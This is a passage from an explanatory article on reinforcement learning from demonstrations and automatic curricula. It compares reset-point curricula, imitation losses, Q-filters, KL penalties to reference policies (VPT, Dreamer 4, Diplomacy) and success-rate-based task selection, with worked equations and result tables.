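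With several demonstrations, the designer also has to decide whether they should share one reset point. Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, give each demonstration its own, and move it back once the agent has succeeded from it three times in a row. They also cut each episode short, allowing the agent about a third of the steps that the demonstrator took from the same state. They measured how long an agent took to succeed from the first states of five demonstrations on simulated robot-arm tasks:

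| Starts | Shortened episodes | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reset points | Yes | 241,000 |
| Separate reset points | No | 335,000 |
| One shared reset point | Yes | 415,000 |
| Random points along the demonstrations | Yes | More than 1,000,000 |

An agent that can succeed from the initial states of five demonstrations may still fail when the objects start in different positions. Tao and colleagues therefore add a second stage, a *forward curriculum*, which samples 1,000 starts from the task's real start-state distribution and concentrates training on those from which the agent sometimes succeeds. This stage helped most when there were few demonstrations. The full method was the only one tested that achieved some success on all 21 tasks.

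Whether training works can still depend on the choice of demonstrations. In a task where the arm inserts a peg into a hole, training succeeded in only two of five runs with one set of five demonstrations, but in all five runs with another. Bad sets seem to be rare, since only one of 30 runs with different random sets failed.

### When the agent can't start mid-route

All of these methods place the agent partway along a route. On a physical robot, an engineer may be able to put every object back in position, but each joint's speed is hard to reproduce. In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reset the agent only to the first state of a demonstration and move the goal instead.

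The program counts how often the agent has come close to each state in the demonstration, and finds the furthest state the agent has come close to at least, say, 100 times. It then picks a goal at random from the states within 10% of the demonstration's length on either side. The agent tries to reach the goal, and then a second policy, trained to copy the demonstrator's actions, takes over and explores further. As the agent improves, the goals move towards the end of the task.

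Duan and colleagues tested this on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with 10 or 20 demonstrations each. On the three hardest, it was the only method tested that reached a high success rate. Performance dropped considerably when they always used the final goal or moved the goal forward on a fixed timetable. Replacing the copying policy with random actions slowed learning.

Duan and colleagues reset each training episode to the exact first state of a demonstration, and they name this requirement as a key limitation. It is weaker than having to restore a state in mid-movement, but outside a simulator someone still has to put everything back in place. The experiments do not show that the method works without a simulator.

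### What the score fixes and what the reset points fix

Salimans and Chen's agent resembles its demonstration partly because the score rewards any player for collecting the valuable items. A rollout also counts as a success only if the agent at least matches the demonstrator's score, so an agent that skips a diamond has to make up the points elsewhere.

The reset points determine other parts of the route. A saved state records everything in the game, such as which keys the character holds and which doors are open. Suppose the demonstrator had one key and used it on the left of two doors. Every reset point after that has the left door open, and the agent learns to play well from there. When the reset point moves back to the choice between the doors, the agent has no experience of what lies behind the right one.

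If the right-hand route requires ten correct guesses between two actions, an agent guessing at random succeeds there on average once in 1,024 attempts. Out of 1,000 rollouts split evenly between the routes, it would see hundreds of successes on the left and, on average, half a success on the right. The update then makes the agent choose left more often, which gives it even fewer chances to learn the right-hand route, even if both routes give the same reward.

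Starting an agent from points along a demonstration can make it harder for the agent to find a better route. Resnick and colleagues describe a maze in which the demonstrated path leads away from a shortcut near the start. They expect an agent trained in the ordinary way to find the shortcut more easily, because it always begins nearby, while their own agent spends most of its early training in the wrong part of the maze.

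Agents are less likely to keep a demonstrator's wasteful habits, provided that those habits lower the agent's return. Backplay's maze experiments penalized the agent for every step, and some demonstrations were ten steps longer than the shortest path. Agents trained on these still came within five steps of the shortest path in 99% of mazes. Ecoffet and colleagues saw agents stop visiting dead ends in Montezuma's Revenge, which they attribute to discounting. The shortened episodes used by Tao and colleagues also discourage wasted steps, because an agent that copies the demonstrator at the same pace runs out of time.

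Starting an agent from a demonstrator's states doesn't force it to adopt the demonstrator's style. Salimans and Chen's agent departed from the demonstration where it could gain by doing so. It picked up extra diamonds, and at one point a key reappeared after enough time had passed, which let the agent continue by a different route. Salimans and Chen hadn't known that the key could reappear. Resnick and colleagues' agent learned to "throw" bombs in Pommerman, which neither its demonstrator nor any earlier competitor had done.

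It is harder to say how much of the remaining resemblance comes from the demonstration, because Salimans and Chen trained only one agent, from one demonstration. They did not compare it with an agent trained from a demonstration that used the keys in a different order.

When the reward depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal, the demonstrations have more influence on how it gets there. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to put an object on a shelf. In some of the routes their search found, the arm threw the object onto the shelf, and in others it set the object down gently, but both earned the reward. A designer who wants gentle placement could keep only the gentle demonstrations, but the agent might still learn to throw if throwing turned out to be quicker, because nothing in the reward would prevent it.

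The search also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that lets the character stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level in 2019, the highest-scoring route used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those routes before the second stage. The score rewards using the bug, so this isn't imported behaviour. Removing the routes makes the bug harder to find, but an agent that found it during training would still gain from using it.

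In some newer methods, the demonstrator's actions influence the agent more directly. Tao and colleagues take half of each training batch from the demonstrations during the first stage. The agent isn't trained to copy those actions, but it gets better information about them than about alternatives that nobody tried. In Duan and colleagues' method, the agent practises reaching states that the demonstrator passed through. At test time, it aims for a final state predicted by a network trained only on how the demonstrations ended. The agent could therefore pick up an incidental detail that those endings share, as an agent can from a single saved goal state.

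### Brittleness away from the route

An agent that has practised along one route may not have learned how to return to it after leaving it. The scores on Montezuma's Revenge fit this explanation. Up to 30 idle actions at the start did little harm, but sticky actions, which can push the character off course at any moment, reduced the agent's score by more than four-fifths. Salimans and Chen note that such disturbances also hurt human players, though less.

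Starting from a demonstration doesn't have to produce such a fragile agent. Ecoffet and colleagues' 2019 agents also started along recorded routes, and they averaged more than four times as many points under sticky actions. Training with sticky actions probably helped, but these agents also had ten demonstrations instead of one, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

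Where a demonstration stops can matter more than its score. Salimans and Chen's demonstration never finished the game's third level. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave their search game-specific information, it produced demonstrations that scored only 35,200 to 51,900 points but did finish that level. Later levels are almost identical to the third, so agents trained from these demonstrations could continue past it, and they averaged 666,474 points.

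New layouts are a harder test. Resnick and colleagues' maze agents failed on mazes they had not trained on. Their Pommerman agent, trained on 100 maps, won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new ones, roughly twice what would be expected if it were only as good as its opponents, but its win rate on individual maps ranged from 18% to 85%.

Resets can also leave an agent with poor memory skills. Many places in Pitfall look alike but require different actions, so a player has to remember which rooms came before. An agent that starts in the middle of the game hasn't seen those rooms, and replaying a few recorded actions supplies only the most recent part of the history. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest this is one reason their 2019 agents failed to learn from full-length Pitfall demonstrations, although they succeeded with shorter ones.

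## Learning from demonstrations and reward together

The backward algorithm takes its starting states from a demonstration and makes little use of the recorded actions. Other methods also train the agent on those actions, so it can learn the demonstrator's style as well as the route.

The habits that an agent keeps from a demonstrator depend largely on whether the demonstrations still influence training at the end. If the training objective still favours imitating the demonstrator, the final policy is a compromise between imitation and reward, and it can keep habits that lower its return. If that influence fades to zero, those habits should disappear, provided that the agent still tries the alternatives. Habits that don't lower return can survive in either case.

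| Where the demonstration enters | What training does with it | Influence at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory | Learns from recorded steps alongside the agent's own | The recordings stay, but only some methods also reward copying |
| An added imitation loss | Penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones | Fades or stays, depending on the weight |
| The first steps of the episode | Lets an older policy play the opening | None |
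| The starting weights | Trains the policy to imitate before any reward | Nothing in the objective, but nothing removes the habits either |
| A reference policy | Penalises the agent for leaving it | Stays unless the weight falls to zero |

### In the agent's memory

Many learning algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that each consist of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They repeatedly draw batches of these steps to improve their estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. These updates don't depend on who chose the action, so a demonstrator's steps can go into the same buffer.

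The difficulty is that a demonstration usually contains only one action for each state. The network's estimates for all the other actions have no data behind them and may be far too high. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, dealt with this by adding a loss in the demonstrated states:

max_a [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_D).

Here a_D is the demonstrator's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only when the network's estimate for the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than its estimate for any other action. Suppose the network estimates 10 for the demonstrator's action and 10.5 for an action that is in fact better. The loss is then 11.3 − 10 = 1.3, and training lowers the estimate for the better action and raises the estimate for the demonstrator's.

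This influence lasts throughout training. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before it starts playing, and afterwards it never deletes them or drops the margin loss. In the hardest Atari games, it drew on them more often as training went on, because it replays steps more often when it predicts their outcomes badly.

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) objected that a loss of this kind can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. That was too pessimistic, since Hester and colleagues' agent beat its best human demonstration in 14 of 42 games. The margin applies only in demonstrated states, and even there the ordinary learning updates work against it. In Road Runner, agents typically find a scoring trick very unlike human play. The agent with human demonstrations scored higher than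 one without for the first 36 million steps and about the same afterwards, so the demonstrations don't seem to have held it back for long.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, dropped imitation altogether. Their method, RLPD, draws half of every batch from earlier data and half from the agent's own experience, and it does so throughout training. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards

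r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in the next state, whatever the demonstrator did there. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. The algorithm therefore learns how good the demonstrator's actions are without ever trying to match them.

Ball and colleagues use layer normalisation to limit the estimates for untried actions. It rescales the network's internal signals so that no estimate can exceed a limit set by the final layer's weights. RLPD beat earlier methods on three tasks for a simulated hand with only 22 human demonstrations, but without the normalisation it made no progress on any of them. Changing the share of earlier data made little difference, and half was the best compromise.

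RLPD has since become a starting point for work on physical robots, including the software suite *SERL* (2024). *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises RLPD's random half-and-half draw for ignoring which recorded steps are still useful to the current policy, and actively selects useful steps instead.

RLPD can still import the demonstrator's behaviour, although its objective does not favour it. If every recording in the small gridworld shows the route over the wall, the agent learns the value of that route first and then has no reason to switch.

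### An added imitation loss

Nair and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, with a reward only when every block was in place. They put 100 human demonstrations in the agent's memory and drew 128 recorded steps for each update. On these they added the loss

L = Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖²,

the squared difference between the movement that the policy would make and the one that the demonstrator made. The policy moves in the direction λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L, where J is the expected return and the two λs are fixed weights. As they point out, this ties the agent to the demonstrations for good and prevents it from becoming much better than them.

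They solved this with a *Q-filter*, which counts a recorded step only if

Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, π(s_i)),

that is, if the agent's own estimates rate the demonstrator's action above the agent's. The influence then fades state by state as the agent improves, without a timetable. The table gives the success rates.

| Blocks and reward | Imitation only | Warm start, then reinforcement learning | Filtered imitation loss | Filtered loss plus resets to demonstrated states |
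|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at the end only | 65% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3, at the end only | 1% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 4, at the end only | Not reported | Not reported | 1% | 54% |
| 4, for each block | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5, for each block | Not reported | Not reported | 49% | 50% |
| 6, for each block | Not reported | Not reported | 4% | 32% |

The figures for four or more blocks come from only one or two runs each. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded on the tasks where it was tried. An agent with the demonstrations in its memory but no imitation loss learned to add one block to the tower and then paused, because adding another risked knocking over the blocks already in place. RLPD later did well without an imitation loss, but on different tasks and with other improvements, so the two results don't conflict directly.

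The filter depends on estimates that are poor early in training. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the filter did worse than a smoothly falling weight in every test, possibly because early errors switched off useful guidance. *SCAPE* (2021) notes that the filter's abrupt switching can keep the policy from settling. It still prefers the filter, because a falling weight doesn't stop the agent from copying bad actions while the weight is high.

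Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, used a falling weight. Their method, DAPG, begins with a warm start, meaning supervised training on the demonstrations, and then updates the policy with

g = Σ_agent ∇ln π(a|s) A(s, a) + Σ_demo ∇ln π(a|s) w_k,

w_k = 0.1 × 0.95^k × max A.

The first sum runs over the agent's own steps. A(s, a) is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The second sum runs over the demonstrations and makes the recorded actions more likely. Its weight depends on the largest current advantage and on a factor that shrinks by 5% with every iteration k, leaving 8% of the factor after 50 iterations and 0.6% after 100.

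DAPG learned to control a simulated hand with 24 joints, using 25 demonstrations per task. It learned to move a ball to a target in the equivalent of 5.8 robot hours, compared with 98 for an agent that had carefully designed progress rewards instead of demonstrations. For hammering a nail, the times were 6.1 and 50 hours. An agent with neither demonstrations nor progress rewards didn't learn either task.

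The demonstrations also brought in behaviour that the designers wanted. Agents trained without them held objects in odd ways and often failed when the object's size or weight changed. DAPG's agents moved more like people and coped better with such changes, which Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute to the robustness of human strategies. But the comparison agents learned from the progress rewards, which may have caused some of the odd movements. DAPG's agents reached 90% success within 30 to 55 iterations, when the decay factor was still at 21% to 6% of its starting value, so the demonstrations were still influencing training.

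### A slower demonstrator

Demonstrations are often slow. In *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers recorded demonstrations by moving real robot hands through each task 20 times. The recordings were slow and imperfect but still halved the learning time. A small example shows when the agent will also learn to be slow.

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a fast route of 6 moves or a slow one of 10, and the demonstrator always took the slow one. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on the last move, the fast route returns 0.9510 and the slow one 0.9135. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the slow route and λ the weight on imitation. The agent maximises

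0.9135p + 0.9510(1 − p) + λ ln p.

The last term is the log-probability of the demonstrator's choice, which supervised imitation maximises. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = λ/0.0375, or p = 1 if λ is larger than 0.0375.

| Imitation weight | How often the best policy takes the slow route |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | Always |
| Fixed at 0.03 | 80% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 27% |
| 0.1 × 0.95^k, at iteration 10 | Always |
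| 0.1 × 0.95^k, at iteration 50 | 21% |
| 0.1 × 0.95^k, at iteration 100 | 1.6% |

With a fixed weight, the agent never stops taking the slow route, and how often it does so depends on how the weight compares with the return it loses. The discount factor matters as much as the weight. With γ = 0.999, the slow route reduces the discounted return by only 0.004, so even a fixed weight of 0.01 makes the agent take it every time.

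As the weight falls, the best policy stops taking the slow route, but a real learner may not reach that policy. While the weight is high, the agent learns to take the slow route almost always. If its probability of doing so, p, reaches 0.999, it tries the fast route about once in a thousand rollouts. A standard policy-gradient update shifts the agent towards the fast route in proportion to p(1 − p), which is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. The agent can therefore keep taking the slow route after the weight has fallen, especially if it fell quickly.

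If the two routes are equally long, any fixed weight on imitation makes the agent always copy the demonstrator. If the weight falls during training, the routes eventually score equally, but by then the agent has learned to take the demonstrator's route and gets no extra reward for switching.

### The first steps of the episode

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, use an existing policy to carry the agent towards the goal. This *guide policy* may come from imitation, from earlier reinforcement learning or from a hand-written program. Training goes as follows:

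1. Let the guide play the first h steps of every episode, with h initially equal to the full length of the task.
2. Let the learning policy play the rest, and update it from the results.
3. When the two together reach a set level of performance, reduce h. Stop when h is zero.

The effect is similar to moving a reset point back along a demonstration, but the method doesn't need to reset the environment to chosen states, because the guide acts until it reaches each starting state. The guide also doesn't need to play well. The theory, which has the same form as Kakade and Langford's bound, requires only that the guide visits the states an optimal policy would visit, even if it often chooses the wrong action there.

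On a simulated task where a robot arm has to lift any object from a table, the method succeeded 91% of the time with only 20 demonstrations. The same learning algorithm with the demonstrations in its memory scored 0%, and imitation alone scored 19%. With 20,000 demonstrations, all three methods scored between 92% and 95%. The advantage also depended on the task. When Uchendu and colleagues added the guide to another algorithm on a door-opening task with the full dataset, its average score fell from 50 to 29.

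Drawing h at random for each episode eventually worked about as well on the grasping tasks, though learning was slower at first. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the two ideas by drawing h at random below a limit that shrinks to zero as performance improves.

Uchendu and colleagues warn that the final policy can inherit the guide's biases, even though the guide eventually stops controlling any part of the episode and the objective never favours its actions. As with reset points along a demonstration, the agent has trained mainly from the situations the guide led it into, so it tends to head for them once it acts from the start of the episode itself.

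### Starting weights

When demonstrations are used only for a warm start, the objective in later training does not include them. How much the network retains from them depends on how that training changes it, and sometimes it retains very little. In the block-stacking experiments, agents with a warm start did no better than imitation alone, because the policy had learned from the demonstrations but the critic, the network that estimates returns, had not. The untrained critic's estimates were so poor that the policy lost its pretrained skills in the first round of training.

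The best-known success of a warm start is AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2016. Hester and colleagues describe how it first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million examples, then improved by playing against itself. Human play influenced more of the finished program than its starting weights. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues report that the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating one. Yet they used the imitating network to suggest moves for the program's search because the search worked better with it. They suspected that human players consider a more varied set of promising moves.

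A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The two programs differed in many other ways, so the researchers trained the new network on human games for comparison. That network predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within a day.

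Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. Every game has a winner, so even two random players produce a reward signal, and in self-play the opponent improves as the agent does. A robot learning to turn a key has no such opponent, and may never succeed and receive a reward.

AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, discovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players use, and later shifted towards some that they didn't use. Resemblance to human play is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned its behaviour from demonstrations.

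### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Another way to protect what the agent learned from demonstrations is to freeze a copy of the imitating policy and penalise the agent for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln [ P(a) / Q(a) ],

which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they differ.

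Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used this penalty to train an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. Finding a diamond takes many steps, from chopping wood to smelting iron. They trained one network on 1,962 hours of recordings to work out which keys a player was pressing, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained a second network to imitate the players, first on the labelled video and then on videos about the early game. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

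The final agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players given the same task reached these goals in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward. An agent with the same warm start but no penalty stopped improving after 100,000 episodes, probably because it forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while still learning to chop wood.

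The weight on the penalty began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% with every iteration, so that the agent could eventually maximise the reward however much its behaviour had to change. But a shrinking penalty can still be substantial when the computing budget runs out. Training lasted about 4,000 iterations, so the last update still used about 13.5% of the original weight (0.9995^4000 ≈ 0.135).

Baker and colleagues also used the penalty to replace the reward that many algorithms give an agent for acting randomly when it doesn't know which action is best. They intended the agent to do what the human players did when all actions looked equally good. This is sensible for exploration, since human habits tend to lead somewhere interesting, but it also means the agent is designed to pick up human habits that don't lower its reward.

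Imitation can also exaggerate a habit. Human players do nothing in 35% of frames, sometimes because they have stepped away from the game. In many cases, early versions of the imitating network did nothing over 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues removed the frames in which players did nothing from the data, which made the agent craft more.

Human video later turned out to be unnecessary for finding diamonds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect them without human data or a curriculum, and it did so reliably. DreamerV3 learns to predict the results of its actions and practises inside those predictions. The comparison with the video-trained agent is uneven, because DreamerV3 had simplified crafting commands, while the other agent had to drag items with a mouse, which makes random success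 much rarer.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, which learned to get diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. It never entered the real game during training, but practised in a simulation it had learned from the recordings. Its penalty for departing from the imitating policy kept a fixed weight of 0.3. This lasting penalty also helps keep the agent away from situations that no recorded player reached, where the learned simulation is probably least reliable.

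The two agents' penalties also use KL divergence in opposite directions, which affects what behaviour the agents can import. Suppose the reference policy takes each of two routes half the time, and the agent always takes the first. The video-trained agent's penalty, KL(reference‖agent), is infinite because the agent never takes the second route. Dreamer 4's penalty, KL(agent‖reference), is only ln 2, or about 0.69, and becomes infinite only if the agent does something that the reference never does. The video-trained agent's penalty therefore preserves the full range of the demonstrators' habits, while Dreamer 4's lets the agent drop some of them but discourages new ones.

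### When human habits are the aim

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, a game in which players build armies in real time, with human data used at several points. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained it to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they penalised it for departing from the imitation policy. They also gave it extra reward for matching statistics from human games, such as the order in which a player constructed the first 20 buildings and units. This kept it practising a wide range of human strategies that it was unlikely to discover alone. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, but the penalty and the extra rewards stayed in its training, so they shaped its play along with the reward for winning.

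In the board game Diplomacy, human habits were necessary for good play. Seven players compete for territory, and each needs the cooperation of others to get far. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without human data on the version of the game that allows no conversation. It learned to play in a way that was incompatible with agents trained on human games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy is safe against any opponent, but with seven players there can be several stable ways to play. An agent that has learned a different one from the other players does badly, even if it plays well among copies of itself.

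In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues therefore had each simulated player maximise

expected return − λ KL(π‖τ),

where τ is a policy that imitates human players. The penalty stays in the final objective on purpose. Two agents trained this way entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and both had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games. The convention that a designer would want to remove from a warehouse robot was, in this case, what made the agent able to cooperate.

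### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

Much recent robot work starts from *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and produce movements. Almost all of these models have already learned from demonstrations, so designers now mostly choose how much demonstrations should influence further training.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of combining demonstrations with reward on simulated tasks with sparse rewards for progress. They first trained a policy to imitate 2,000 demonstrations. They then started one agent from that policy's weights, penalized a second for deviating from the policy, and gave a third an imitation loss on the original demonstrations. The weight on the penalty and on the imitation loss stayed constant for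 100,000 steps, fell to zero over the next 200,000, and stayed at zero for the rest of the million steps. The last four columns of the table give success rates under conditions that differed from training.

| Method | Steps | Familiar conditions | Changed actions | Changed language | Changed visuals | Average under change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
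| Reinforcement learning | 1 million | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 million | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Warm start | 1 million | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Fading reference penalty | 1 million | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Fading imitation loss | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The fading reference penalty matched ordinary reinforcement learning with half the training. Even the ordinary agent began from a model trained on a small set of demonstrations, so demonstrations influenced all of these agents.

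The warm-started agent shows the clearest hint of imported behaviour. The imitating policy was weakest when the actions changed, at 0.46. The agent that inherited its weights reached only 0.51 in that condition, compared with 0.67 for the agent that started without them. The agents with a fading penalty or loss had no such weakness, although their objectives included the demonstrations for the first 300,000 steps and the warm-started agent's never did. Apparently, the influence of demonstrations can be easier to remove when it comes from a term in the objective than when it comes from inherited weights. Poyarkov and colleagues likewise suspect that a policy becomes harder to change once it has fitted the demonstrations closely. This evidence is suggestive at best because each method had only one or two training runs, and longer training might remove the weakness.

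They also tested a penalty that never faded. It did somewhat worse than the fading one under familiar conditions (0.86 compared with 0.93) and about the same under changed ones (0.75 compared with 0.77). Lower starting weights reduced performance more. With a sixth of the usual weight, the success rate under familiar conditions was 0.68, below that of the agent with no penalty. There is no obvious reason for a weak penalty to do worse than none, so this may be chance.

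Designers can also make the reward depend less on demonstrations. Many robot systems supplement a sparse reward with a network that estimates progress. This network usually learns from expert recordings, so its estimates can be wrong for the clumsy and failed attempts that the agent has to learn from. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, instead train the network on the robot's own attempts to predict the probability that the current attempt will succeed. The only label needed for each attempt is whether it succeeded.

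At each step the agent's reward is the predicted probability of success minus 1, so the penalty is smaller when success looks likely. On real robots, updating this reward as the policy improved raised overall success rates by 20% to 26%. The reward no longer encodes an expert's idea of progress, but it isn't potential-based, so it may change which policy is best. The robots also started with policies trained on demonstrations, and it isn't possible to tell from the reported success rates which of the demonstrators' habits they kept.

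## Choosing practice tasks by success rate

Demonstrations help with a task that somebody can already do. Often a designer has no demonstrations but can set many tasks, such as sending a robot to any point in a building. An untrained agent can do some of these, but the designer doesn't know which, or in what order to set the rest. An *automatic curriculum* determines both during training, usually by tracking how often the agent succeeds.

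### Why middling success teaches most

Suppose each attempt at a task earns a reward R of 1 or 0, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The mean of R is p. Since R² = R, the mean of R² is also p, so the variance is

Var(R) = p − p² = p(1 − p).

This is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and largest at p = 0.5. It matters because policy-gradient algorithms learn by comparing better-than-average attempts with worse ones, and they have nothing to compare if every attempt earns the same reward.

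Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the link exact for a basic policy-gradient learner whose tasks each involve a single decision. They proved that one attempt moves the policy's parameters towards their best values by an expected

2ηp(1 − p/p*),

where η is the learning rate and p* is the highest success rate that any policy can reach on the task. When p* = 1, this is proportional to p(1 − p), which Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call a task's *learnability*. They also explain it more informally. The agent has a chance p of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement.

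Each task's sampling weight is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The last column shows the cruder rule from the reverse curriculum, which samples equally from all tasks with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9.

| Success rate | p(1 − p) | Share of practice | Share under the 0.1–0.9 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 34% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 52% | 50% |
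| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 10% | 0% |

Rutherford and colleagues run the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keep the 1,000 that score as most learnable. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. They then repeat the selection with a fresh batch.

The proof by Tzannetos and colleagues assumes that practising one task has no effect on any other. The score therefore estimates how much the agent will improve at the task it practises, but not whether this improvement will help with the task the designer cares about.

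### Goals at the edge of the agent's ability

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the 0.1–0.9 rule to goals instead of starting states. Their method, Goal GAN, trains one neural network to propose goals and another to judge whether they are of the right difficulty:

1. Run the untrained policy and train the first network to propose places that it already reaches.
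2. Draw 200 goals from this network and 100 from a store of earlier goals.
3. Train the policy on these goals.
4. Label each goal by whether its success rate was between 0.1 and 0.9.
5. Use the labels to train the judging network, and train the proposing network to produce goals that the judge accepts. Return to step 2.

A simulated four-legged robot learned to reach points throughout a U-shaped maze faster when its goals were chosen by success rate than when they were drawn evenly from the whole space, even though only about 20% of the chosen goals had the right difficulty. When Florensa and colleagues kept the evenly drawn goals and penalised the robot for its distance from the goal, it learned to stand still.

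As in the reverse curriculum, the labels are rough. Most goals got no more than four attempts, and a policy with a true success rate of 0.2 on a goal fails all four about 41% of the time. Adding three attempts per goal to make the labels more accurate improved learning only slightly.

*Asymmetric self-play* replaces the proposing network with a second agent. Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who introduced it in 2017, named the proposer Alice and the learner Bob. In the version that Florensa and colleagues tested for their reverse curriculum, Alice walks away from the goal and stops, and Bob has to get back. Alice's reward is

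max(0, t_B − t_A),

where t_A and t_B are the times that Alice and Bob take. If Alice walks for 20 steps and Bob fails to return within a limit of 500, Alice earns 480. The best choice for Alice is the nearest place from which Bob can't yet return, which ought to produce a steadily harder curriculum.

In a simple maze, Bob never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starting states. To find out why, Florensa and colleagues built a toy version in which Bob could return from anywhere within a fixed radius. Within ten rounds of training, Alice settled on one small patch just outside the radius and ignored equally good places in other directions. They then enlarged the radius to simulate Bob improving. Bob could now return from the patch faster than Alice could walk there, so Alice got zero reward and had no signal for where to go next, which is itself a sparse-reward problem. This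 happened partly because this Alice could favour only one direction at a time, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues saw similar behaviour with a more flexible Alice.

### Following learning progress

A designer can't tell from success rates alone whether the agent has half learned a skill or the task depends on luck. If the task is to guess a coin flip, p stays at 0.5, so the task always gets the highest possible score even though there is nothing to learn. The formula from Tzannetos and colleagues gives the correct score of zero, because p* is also 0.5, but a designer rarely knows p*. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks, and Florensa and colleagues assume that some policy can reliably reach any goal that is reachable at all.

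*Learning-progress* methods instead favour tasks on which the success rate is changing. They are often called teacher–student methods, because a teacher program picks the tasks and a student agent attempts them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) keeps two running averages of the success rate for each task, one slower than the other, and gives more practice to tasks where the two differ. It adjusts the averages so that changes at low success rates count for more, and corrects for the success rate of random actions.

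This works for a list of separate tasks. When tasks vary continuously, such as by the height of a hurdle, the agent may never meet the same one twice. ALP-GMM, which Portelas and colleagues published in 2019, compares the return on each new task with the return on the most similar earlier one. It then groups tasks into clusters and samples more often from the clusters where returns have changed most.

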